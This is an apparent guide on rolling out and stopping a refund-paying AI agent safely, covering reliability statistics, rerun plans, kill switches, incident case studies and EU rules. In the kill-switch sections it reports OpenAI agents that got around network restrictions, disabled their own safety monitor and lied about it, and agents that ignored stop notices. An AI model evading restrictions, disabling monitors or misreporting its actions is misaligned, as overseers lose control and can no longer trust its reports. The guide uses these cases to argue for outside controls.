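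That is the best case. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, causing about 96 deaths along the way. Kalra and Paddock also observed that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as they improve, because failures are so rare.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars would need only six weeks to collect the miles, but a company would have to put 10,000 unproven cars on the road. Likewise, the shop could judge its agent on closures sooner by letting it handle all of them, but that is the risk it wants to avoid.

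Another remedy is to count a more common event. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a system safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take only about a million miles. Seat belts and air bags, which driverless cars also have, keep many crashes from becoming fatal. For the shop, a comparable event might be an attempted payment to the wrong card that the server blocks. If such attempts are common, the shop can learn about them long before one gets through.

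Experience since then fits this pattern. Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do. The Drive puts the distance driven at about 50 million miles, which is ample for comparing crash rates but less than a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock required for deaths. In Austin the cars crashed slightly more often than people, which TechSpot attributes to the small number of miles there. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them. The shop couldn't calculate an error rate either if it logged only the agent's errors and not the cases it got right.

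#### How far ahead a clean record reaches

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much longer a system can run before the risk of a first mishap exceeds a chosen limit. They call this amount of future operation the confidence horizon. Calculating it is a more modest goal than proving a low failure rate for all time.

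In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, "confidence" describes how often an unsafe fleet would pass the test, but in Bishop and colleagues' method, it is the probability, given everything the assessor knows, that no mishap will happen. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that these meanings are radically different, although people commonly base decisions on either kind of confidence.

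The calculation starts from a belief that the assessor can defend before operation begins, namely a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, the fault causes a mishap with some unknown probability q per case. After T clean cases, the probability that the next F cases are also clean is:

```
        P + (1 - P) × (1 - q)^(T + F)
        -----------------------------
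          P + (1 - P) × (1 - q)^T
```

The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. A frequent fault would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one probably won't show up soon, so that value lies in between.

Suppose the shop is 92% sure that its payment code has no fault that could pay a customer twice, and the code has handled 1,500 cases without a double payment. The fault that would most reduce confidence in the next 7,500 cases is one that causes a double payment about once in 4,100 cases. Such a fault had a 69% chance of not appearing in the first 1,500 cases and has an 84% chance of appearing in the next 7,500. Even if any fault in the code occurs at this rate, the shop can still be 95% confident that the next 7,500 cases will include no double payments.

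The result depends only on P and on the ratio of future cases to past ones. For 95% confidence, Bishop and colleagues' figures work out like this:

| Belief beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Future cases per past clean case | After 1,500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 300 |
| 82% | 1 | 1,500 |
| 92% | 5 | 7,500 |
| 95% | 100 | 150,000 |

In the last row, almost all of the confidence comes from the shop's initial belief. A clean record supports a moderate extension, but a claim about a much longer future period needs other grounds.

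The horizon is a number of cases, so it covers less calendar time when traffic grows. In a canary on 5% of requests, the shop collects 1,500 clean cases in 30 days, and its horizon of another 7,500 cases would last 150 days at that rate. If it moved straight to full traffic, the same horizon would last seven and a half days. If it went to 20% first, it would have a total of 7,500 clean cases after another 30 days, and its horizon at full traffic would then be 37 days. Bishop and colleagues show the same effect with a company that tests five vehicles for two years. Adding ten vehicles a month after that cuts the horizon to 10 months, but if the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

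The starting belief is the weakest part of the argument. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Both teams had developed and checked their systems at great expense.

Bishop and colleagues also find it plausible that a simple, well-checked system is free of faults, but not a complex one that depends on machine learning. The method therefore suits the shop's switch, caps and payment code, but not the model's judgement, because nobody should assign a substantial probability to the model never erring. For complex systems like the model, they offer a version that works for short periods, in which the assessor believes only that the failure rate is very low. If the shop believes that serious errors occur at most once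 in 100,000 cases, allowing for those errors adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the risk over the next 1,500 cases, but could add much more over the next 50,000.

A single mishap removes all confidence under this method, and Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended it to cover recovery. Losing all confidence is a reasonable response to a double payment. The shop expects ordinary wrong decisions every day, so it should use the scores from the shadow run for those.

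### When a clean record is worth less than it looks

The 3/n bound assumes that the 299 cases are independent. If a pallet of lamps arrives broken, though, dozens of customers may send nearly the same request, and an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle them all correctly. If the cases come in groups of ten near-copies, there are only about 30 independent ones, which only rule out error rates above 9.5%, rather than above 1%.

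*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that even doubt about whether tests are independent reduces the confidence that a clean run can support. In one of its examples, lengthening a clean run eventually lowers confidence, perhaps because so many tests without a failure suggests that the tests were too much alike. The shop can reduce this problem by drawing its cases at random from several weeks and counting near-copies as one.

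Many errors can also occur at once. If a customer finds a sentence that makes the agent pay when it shouldn't, she may post it online, and the agent will then make the same mistake hundreds of times. A shadow run gives almost no warning of this, because nobody profits from tricking an agent that can't pay. Staff have to write such requests themselves to test the agent, and the cap has to limit the damage from the ones they don't think of.

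Repeating a request shows whether the agent's answer varies, but it doesn't test a new case. After three hundred clean runs of the broken-lamp request, the shop knows that the agent handles that request reliably, but still doesn't know how it treats late deliveries.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence that an agent is ready. Suppose a shop requires a batch of 299 cases with no serious errors, and an agent makes a serious error in 1% of cases. The agent has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the shop tries a new batch after each failure, the agent has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The shop can correct for this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and requiring more error-free cases in each. If it allows up to five, requiring 459 cases per attempt keeps the total chance of a wrong promotion at 5% or less. The same problem arises if a manager checks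 the figures every day and promotes the agent as soon as they look good.

For this reason the shop should write its rule before anyone sees a result:

```
Entry to stage 4 (refunds up to $50, 5% of customers)
Cases:           1,000 requests, drawn at random from 30 days, scored blind
Serious errors:  none; after one, find the cause and draw new cases
Other errors:    at most 10 more than the staff made
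Customer groups: any group with twice the average error rate stays with staff
Attempts:        two, then the manager reviews the whole plan
```

The agent in the example would fail this rule, both because it paid a stranger and because it made 15 more errors than the staff.

### What to rerun after a change

All of these calculations assume that the system and its traffic stay the same. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that under the generally recommended statistical methods, any change to a system or its use voids the earlier record. An agent changes often, sometimes without its operator doing anything. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists new model versions from the provider, edited prompts and updated reference documents as changes that can alter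 behaviour while the application's code stays the same.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues work out when an old version's record can still count for a new one, so that assessors don't have to waste the whole record after every edit. The assessor must believe, with some stated probability, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. This is true when engineers add an independent check that can stop dangerous actions but can't cause them, because the new system is then safe in every case where the old one was. In the shop, a new server rule that blocks refunds to unknown cards can't cause a payment to a stranger, although it may block some legitimate refunds.

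A new model that does better on average doesn't meet this condition, since it may fix 50 kinds of error and introduce two, one of them serious. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also show that with a looser belief of this kind, a longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because a better old version is harder for its replacement to match.

Even when the condition holds, in the paper's most pessimistic case no amount of experience with the old version can make the shop more confident in the new version than it is that the change did no harm. If it is 90% sure of that, it starts with 90% confidence in the new version and can raise that only with cases handled by the new version. Suppose the new version makes serious errors in either 0.1% of cases or just over 1%. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and each case without a serious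 error multiplies them by 0.999/0.99. After 83 such cases they exceed 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence.

For the shop, the main kinds of change call for different work:

| Change | What the old record still supports | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The switch, the caps and the payment code | A replay of old requests, the hand-written worst cases and a full blind-scored shadow run |
| Edited prompt or refund policy | The same, and little about decisions | A replay, then a shadow run with extra cases of the kind the edit concerns |
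| New tool | The payment code, but not the list of side effects | The switch tests, a replay of old tasks in case the agent now uses the new tool for them, and a shadow run of new tasks |
| New payment code or provider | The agent's decisions | Cases in the provider's test mode, including retries, then a small canary |
| Stricter rule on the server | The absence of wrong payments | A replay that counts legitimate refunds the rule would block |
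| Higher refund limit | Decisions below the old limit | Blind scoring of the drafts between the two limits |
| New season, country or type of customer | Decisions on requests that already occurred | A shadow run on the new requests |

To catch unannounced changes, the shop can run the agent on the same 200 old requests every night, without carrying out its decisions, and raise an alarm if more decisions change than usual.

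A change in traffic can increase the error rate even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose it errs on 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of requests about gifts. Its overall error rate is 2.4% if gifts make up 5% of requests in June, and 5.2% if they make up 40% after Christmas. The shop can calculate this in November from its existing scores if it recorded the type of each request. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) takes a similar approach to driverless cars that move from winter to summer conditions. The assessor states how confident they are that the new season is no more dangerous, and can base that on how often each kind of risky situation occurs in the two seasons. Such a comparison can't account for requests that the agent has never received.

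### What operators have published

Few operators have published shadow or canary results for agents built on language models. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 such systems for running online services, found in a literature search that ended in August 2026. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. The evidence for those two came from a user study and from interactive test systems. Neither had results from a canary or another controlled comparison in production, the only kind of evidence that Zhao and colleagues accept as showing that a system improves outcomes. They rank a shadow run one grade lower because it shows only that people can use a system. Their survey doesn't cover customer service, where better evidence may exist.

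The available figures come from small or indirect tests. The statistics in *RecSys Factory* are from a pilot of 16 runs over eight days with test users, before the full release to the company's operators. Even if all 16 runs had been clean, they would have ruled out only failure rates above 17%.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* has more cases, but they come from a replay. The company rebuilt the exact inputs of recorded production decisions and compared the new model's answers with what its system had decided at the time. The published agreement rates range from 0.727 to 0.913, but they cover only the 880 of 1,604 test cases that were short enough for the new model. The other 724 cases (45%) had the longest inputs and may well have been harder. A team reading such a result should ask how the agent did on its longest and most complicated requests.

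*The Integrator Advantage* advises against any project like the shop's. It lists autonomous payment among the uses of agents to avoid, along with dismissing employees and controlling safety equipment, and recommends sorting support tickets and checking simple data instead. The shop has no published record of a similar agent to rely on, so its case for going further rests on the $50 limit, the cap and its own scores.

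## Stopping an agent in an emergency

Suppose the shop's agent has reached stage 4, where it pays refunds of up to $50 without approval. One evening, a faulty update stops the server from recording which refunds it has paid. The retry job keeps finding refunds that look unpaid, and it sends one for $40 twice a second. The per-order limit doesn't help because it relies on the same broken record, and in this example the payment provider doesn't reject repeats. The shop should deal with it in this order:

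1. Detect the fault, through an alarm, a complaint or an employee who notices it.
2. Decide to stop the refunds.
3. Turn refunds off at the switch.
4. Wait until every copy of the server has read the new value.
5. Find the in-flight actions, meaning those already sent or queued, and cancel any that haven't gone through.
6. Reverse completed actions where possible.
7. Check the payment provider's own records to confirm that the money has stopped moving.
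8. Find and fix the cause, then restart the agent at a lower stage.

Staff can carry out the first seven steps without knowing the cause. Looking for it before they turn refunds off costs $80 a second.

### Eight minutes of refunds

In the example, each server refreshes its copy of the switch every 15 seconds. The retry job works in batches of 90 refunds and reads the switch only at the start of each batch, so it may need another 45 seconds to finish its current batch.

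| Step | Time | Refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 minutes | 480 | $19,200 |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 360 | $14,400 |
| Propagation to every server | 15 seconds | 30 | $1,200 |
| Draining the queue | 45 seconds | 90 | $3,600 |
| Total | 8 minutes | 960 | $38,400 |

Detecting the fault and deciding to stop the agent take seven of the eight minutes. Refreshing the switch twice as often would save at most $600, and having the retry job check the switch before every refund would save up to $3,600. A better alarm would save far more. The agent normally pays about 450 refunds a day, or one every three minutes, so an alarm set at ten refunds in a minute would rarely go off by mistake. In this fault, it would go off after about five seconds.

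An exposure cap works without an alarm or a decision. A cap of $5,000 an hour would have stopped the payments after 63 seconds and limited the loss to 13% of the actual amount. But the cap covers a rolling 60 minutes, so an hour after the fault began, the first refunds would drop out of the count and the job would start paying again. Reaching the cap should also turn refunds off at the switch and keep them off until people turn them back on.

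### Who may stop it without asking

Since anyone on duty may turn refunds off, everyone on duty has to know when to do it. The shop can put the rule on one card:

```
Refund alarm, no explanation within one minute:  turn refunds off
Money still leaving one minute later:            revoke the agent's payment key
After that:                                      phone the engineer on call
```

Stopping the agent before anyone is sure of a fault is justified, because a needless half-hour stop delays about nine small refunds, while waiting half an hour during the fault costs $144,000.

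Many companies require a second person to approve changes to production settings. Casalboni (2026), in *How should I implement a kill switch for a critical production feature?*, notes that many teams exempt kill switches from this rule or let a small group of on-call staff bypass it. He works for Unleash, which sells feature-flag software, but the advice doesn't depend on its product.

An agent can keep running long after a person starts reviewing what it did. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* adds that an automatic stop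 had failed to trigger, so staff had to end the run by hand. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening.

Fewer people should be able to trigger stops that affect more of the system. A support manager can safely turn off refunds, but cutting a server's network access may take down the whole shop, so that decision should belong to a named engineer on each shift. If the agent is part of rented software, the contract should also specify whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT can trigger the stop, a question IT Brew raises.

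### From the switch to the restart

Before a payment, the server usually checks the switch by reading a copy in its own memory. Casalboni explains that if this copy refreshes every 15 seconds, a change can take up to 15 seconds to reach every running instance of the program. A server that has lost contact with the flag service can miss the change altogether.

Each copy of the server should report the kill switch value it is using and when it last refreshed that value. If one of eight copies misses the change, the loss continues at $10 a second, or $600 a minute. On a graph of total refunds, the line drops by seven eighths, which looks like a successful stop.

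Cancelling the agent's run is a poor substitute for the switch. Agent frameworks, the software libraries programmers use to build agents, provide functions that pause a run for approval, cancel it or end it after a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested such functions using small programs without an AI model, and found that several independently designed frameworks did not reliably prevent side effects. For example, cancelling a run may make a program stop waiting for a refund call without stopping the call itself.

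Once every server reads the switch as "off", staff have to sort the refunds into three groups. They can hold refunds that are still in the shop's queue. If the server sent a refund but got no answer, staff have to look up the refund number at the provider, because a timeout doesn't show whether the money moved. The rest are complete.

A completed refund needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as asking the customer to return the money. The compensating action for a misleading email is a correction. Gulf News similarly points out that halting further changes to customer records does not correct the changes already made.

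Compensation can cause a second accident if the shop automates it in a hurry. A script that tried to recover all 960 refunds using the shop's broken record might also demand money from customers who were owed their refunds. Staff should work from the provider's list while the agent's refunds remain turned off. Handling 960 cases at five minutes each would take 80 hours, so the shop may prefer to send one careful message to everyone and accept that some won't reply.

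The provider's list also serves as the outside check in step 7. The shop's own dashboard wouldn't work in this example because it relies on the faulty record. An agent's account of its own work can't be relied on either. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor and then told the programmer it hadn't.

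The agent should restart at stage 3, where an employee approves every draft, or in shadow mode if nobody is sure of the cause. It should have no part in the decision to restart. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a similar rule. Its system measures how far an agent's behaviour has drifted from a fixed baseline. If the drift soon falls below a threshold, the system may recover by itself. If the drift lasts for a set period, an outside authority must resolve the halt, and the system may not change its own baseline to clear it.

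### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Automated trading at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, failed one morning, and nobody had instructions on when to disconnect it. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to determine when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

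In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few of its eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked. The staged installation helped little because no orders used the flag until 1 August.

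That morning, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept trading because the counter no longer stopped it. While processing 212 customer orders, the router completed over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit was $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked it to any control that could block orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns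 for certain strategies of one trading group.

The staff's response during the 45 minutes made things worse. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to many faults, and the team had no time to test whether it would fix this one. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess about the cause would not have added to the losses. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

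The shop can prevent the original mistake with little effort by giving every new switch a new name, deleting code it no longer uses, and having each server report which version it is running. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

During a Google Cloud outage, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had a way to turn off the faulty code, but full recovery in one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report.

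The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the rollout, so every region looked healthy.

On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields reached Google's databases and spread worldwide within seconds. New code in Service Control couldn't handle the blanks, so the program crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Google had built a "red button" that could turn off the new code.

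| Time from the start | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The red button had reached every region |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The last region, us-central1, had recovered |

After the diagnosis, it took 30 minutes to prepare and distribute the button. A team that relies on a 15-second switch should check whether anyone has to build, approve or install something before the switch can be used.

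Recovery took longer than the stop because, in the largest regions, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Google had to limit how quickly new copies started and send some of the traffic to other databases. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* quotes an earlier Google statement that several products still had problems such as backlogs for up to an hour after the main fix.

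According to Google's report, the missing safeguard was randomised exponential backoff. With this method, a program waits about twice as long after each failure before it tries again, plus a random extra time so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once.

After a day with refunds off, the shop would have a small version of this problem, with about 600 refunds waiting. If staff approved them all and the server sent them at once, they might exceed the provider's limit on requests per minute, and the failed requests would then go to the retry job and add to the load. Sending the refunds at five a minute would take two hours. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, observes that systems run differently during recovery and that this state is very hard to test.

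Having a kill switch may have made the team less careful with the release. Congdon (2025) suspects that they relied on it in place of a feature flag, which would have turned the new check on gradually. He is an outsider inferring this from the report, but he is right to conclude that a kill switch is necessary and doesn't replace rolling out new code gradually.

Google says that a flag would have caught the fault in staging. Hochstein asks how Google knows this, since the code had already run in production for two weeks without failing. A flag would have helped only if somebody had also triggered the faulty code path. For the shop, a week at stage 4 doesn't test retries if the payment provider never times out that week. The conditions for promotion should list the situations that must occur during each stage, and staff should deliberately cause any that don't, in the provider's test mode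 if necessary.

Google also posted its first public notice about an hour late, because the outage had taken down its status page. The shop's switch, alarms and list of phone numbers should work when its main servers don't.

### How much to turn off

Turning off refunds is the narrowest useful stop. If it isn't enough, the shop can stop more:

| Scope | What it stops | What may continue | When to use it |
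|---|---|---|---|
| One type of action | Refunds by the agent, its sub-agents and the retry job | Emails, order lookups and drafts | The fault affects one side effect |
| One agent with its sub-agents | All of that agent's work | Other agents, and payments already sent | The agent misbehaves in several ways |
| All agents | Every agent the shop runs | Staff and ordinary software | The agents share a faulty model, or nobody can tell which one is at fault |
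| Credentials | Every program that uses the revoked key | Programs with another key | Money still leaves after the switch is off |
| Network access | New connections from the agent's machine | Jobs on other machines, and instructions that other systems already hold | The agent is attacking something or sending data out |

The wider stops work only if the shop has prepared for them. If the agent and the staff use the same payment key, revoking it also stops staff from issuing refunds by hand, so the agent needs its own key. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly told IT Brew that companies should list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload an identity whose access they can revoke. To stop all agents, a short script that turns off each flag and checks the result is safer than one parent flag that controls many others. Casalboni warns against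 such parent flags because the rules of parent and child flags are easy to misconfigure.

The table excludes telling the agent to stop because agents don't always obey. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measured whether agents obey a notice from the system they are using. Compliance depended strongly on the model and was weaker when the notice arrived mid-task than when the agent first asked for access. The paper recommends stopping a running agent by ending its process and revoking its credentials.

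A wide stop also interrupts useful work. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that Check Point, another security company, considers a kill switch a last resort except when an attacker has taken over the agent. In the more common case, when an agent pursues its task too persistently, Check Point would block the dangerous step and offer a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without protection.

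Check Point sells this kind of steering, and it reported a laboratory test, not a product's performance. The argument is also weak for the refund fault, where the retry job is making the payments and there is no agent to steer. The argument is still a good reason to start with the narrowest stop that works, and to tell customers whose requests the agent left half finished.

### Automatic cut-offs and products for sale

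A feature sold as a "kill switch" can be much slower than the shop needs. In ServiceNow's software for managing office work, a trigger can start an agent whenever a record meets some condition. A badly written trigger may start the agent on the same record repeatedly, and the customer pays for each run. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that detects these repeated runs.

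A scheduled job checks the triggers once a day. By default, it counts a day as a breach if at least 25 different records have each set off the same agent task five times. It emails a warning after the first day in breach and stronger ones after the second and third. In "enforce" mode, it also disables the trigger on the third consecutive day. The default mode, "warn only", never disables anything.

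This is reasonable protection against a wasteful bill, its stated purpose, but it would not adequately protect against the refund fault. Even in "enforce" mode, the fault could run for more than two days and pay out over $13.8 million. A trigger that fired a thousand times on a single order wouldn't count as a breach, because the rule requires 25 records. Customers can adjust the thresholds, but the check still runs only once a day.

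CrowdStrike's November 2026 product, by contrast, is meant to stop an agent at once. According to CrowdStrike's announcement, an authorised administrator triggers the stop and the product logs every action. CrowdStrike describes stopping the agent where it runs, but says the product does this first at the gateway and "soon" on the machine itself. The announcement includes no stopping times or test results, so a buyer should test the product and measure how long it takes to stop an agent.

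Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objects in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." He thinks the harder problems are knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. The time budget above supports him, because even a product that stopped the refunds instantly would save only the last of the eight minutes unless it also shortened detection or the decision.

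Some products also try to decide when to stop an agent. TechRadar lists one from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a set threshold. The shop should ask what goes into the score, since the agent in this example has done nothing wrong and might keep a perfect score. A cap on money would work whatever the score.

### Drills

Casalboni calls an untested kill switch "a guess". He recommends testing it in the staging copy first, then in production at a quiet time, and repeating the test on a schedule, though he doesn't name an interval. The shop could reasonably start with a weekly automatic test of the switch and a quarterly staff drill, plus an extra test after any change to the payment code, the flag service or the list of side effects.

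Ordinary traffic is too light for the weekly test. The agent pays about 19 small refunds an hour, so on average fewer than one would occur during a two-minute test, and a switch that did nothing would usually pass. A test program can instead request one real $1 refund a second, labelled as the agent's, on purchases the shop has made with its own card. The program should contact each of the eight servers directly. If the requests went to servers at random, 30 of them would miss a particular server about 2% of the time, and that server might be the one with the old code.

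After half a minute, the program turns refunds off, and two minutes later two employees turn them back on. The shop can then judge the result like this:

| Check | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time until the last server reports "off" | 30 seconds at most |
| Refunds sent to the provider after that | None |
| Withheld refunds in the staff queue | Each appears exactly once |
| A refund that an employee issues during the test | It goes through |
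| The message a customer would get | It says that the refund is delayed |
| Refunds after the restart | New ones go through, and withheld ones wait for approval |
| Test orders and temporary settings | Staff have removed them, and a second person has checked |

If any check fails, the agent should go back to drafts until the shop has fixed the problem and repeated the test. The first two checks would have exposed a problem like the one on Knight's eighth server, if the test also covered the new function.

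Knight's history explains the last row. In October 2011, it ran a weekend disaster recovery test with made-up data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response in its order on the much larger loss Knight suffered ten months after the test.

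The quarterly drill tests how quickly the employee on duty turns refunds off. Staff know which month the drill will take place, but not when in that month. The organiser triggers the refund alarm with test orders during a night or weekend shift and times the response. Two minutes would be a good standard. With that response time, an alarm that goes off after five seconds and a 15-second refresh, the $40 fault would cost $11,200 even without a cap, provided the retry job read the switch before every refund.

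Some drills should also include a complication, such as an unreachable flag service or one server that fails to apply the change, so that the employee must move to the next line on the card and revoke the key. The organiser should rehearse this in the test copy first, since restoring a revoked key can take longer than expected. At least once a year, the drill should continue through the restart, with a backlog of several hundred refunds in the provider's test mode.

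## What laws and official guidance require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms in the EU and the UK that trade by algorithm to set limits on a program before they release it and to be able to cancel its orders immediately. The regulation doesn't cover the shop's refund agent because the shop isn't an investment firm. It would most likely cover an AI agent that chose and sent orders for an investment firm, because the duties apply to trading algorithms however they work.

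### Limits on trading algorithms

Article 8 has the heading "Controlled deployment of algorithms". Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must set limits on:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions the strategy may build up
- the number of trading venues, such as exchanges, that receive its orders

Article 8 requires a firm to cap a new program's exposure but lets the firm choose the limits. A firm might start with five shares, orders of up to €10,000, a total position of €200,000 and one exchange. The article doesn't require the firm to start low and raise the limits in steps, so a firm that set every limit at its final level on the first day could still comply.

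Article 15 comes a little closer to requiring a staged rollout. Firms must set limits on market and credit risk that take account of their own experience, including how long they have traded by algorithm. A newcomer should therefore have tighter limits than an established firm with the same capital. But this experience is the firm's, so ten years of algorithmic trading count in its favor even when it releases an algorithm with no record.

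The regulation is stricter about who approves a release. Under Article 5, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment and each substantial update. The firm must also record when it made a material change to the software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. The shop voluntarily keeps similar information in its log of flag changes.

### Cancelling orders at once

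Article 12 requires "kill functionality". In an emergency, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, much as the shop's server labels each refund request with whoever started it.

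Suppose a firm has sent 1,000 orders, of which 400 have traded and 600 are waiting at three exchanges. Kill functionality must cancel the 600, but it can't undo the 400 and doesn't by itself stop the algorithm from sending more. The shop's switch blocks new refunds, but staff have to deal separately with those already in the queue. A firm or a shop needs to be able both to stop new actions and to deal with pending ones, and Article 14 of the regulation accordingly requires separate arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and for managing outstanding orders.

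Article 12 doesn't define "immediately" in seconds or specify when to use the function or who decides. Article 14 requires the firm to write its own policy on using the function, train staff in its emergency arrangements and test those arrangements once a year. The shutdown must not cause disorder in the market. The shop's weekly tests and quarterly drills are much more frequent than the yearly test Article 14 requires.

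Several of the regulation's other controls would also help the shop:

- **A cut-off that stays off.** After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated employee re-enables it (Article 15). This is aimed at the kind of runaway repetition that ruined Knight Capital's morning in 2012.
- **Exceptions for one trade at a time.** If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The exception covers that trade only (Article 15).
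- **A test at double load.** Once a year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months (Article 10). If the shop's busiest day brought 2,000 requests, it would test with 4,000.
- **A second watcher.** The trader in charge monitors the algorithm in real time, and so does a risk function that doesn't report to the trader (Article 16). The firm also has to test whether the people with authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

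The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, so there are now two versions. In the UK version, Article 8 still has the European Commission's original wording, and Article 12 has not changed since the UK took over the regulation at the end of 2020. The UK changed Article 9, which covers the annual self-assessment, in October 2025. The EU can amend its version separately, so a firm there should check the current EU text.

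### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a way to stop an AI system only if it classes the system as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Issuing refunds in a shop isn't on the list, but an agent that sorted the shop's job applications would probably be high-risk.

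Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, the weakness that Anthropic's and Yan's approval tests measured. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the article sets no time limit for a stop. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

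These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duty doesn't apply yet, so there are no rulings on whether a switch that blocks an agent's actions while its model keeps running would satisfy it. Such a switch is clearly a way to intervene, but whether it also halts the system depends on what counts as the system. The Act regulates whole systems, which for an agent would include its tools as well as its model. If the server blocks everything the agent tries to do, the agent no longer affects anybody, and requests waiting in a staff queue are a reasonable example of a safe state. But the Act defines an AI system largely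 by its outputs, including recommendations and decisions, and a model that still produces them hasn't obviously halted.

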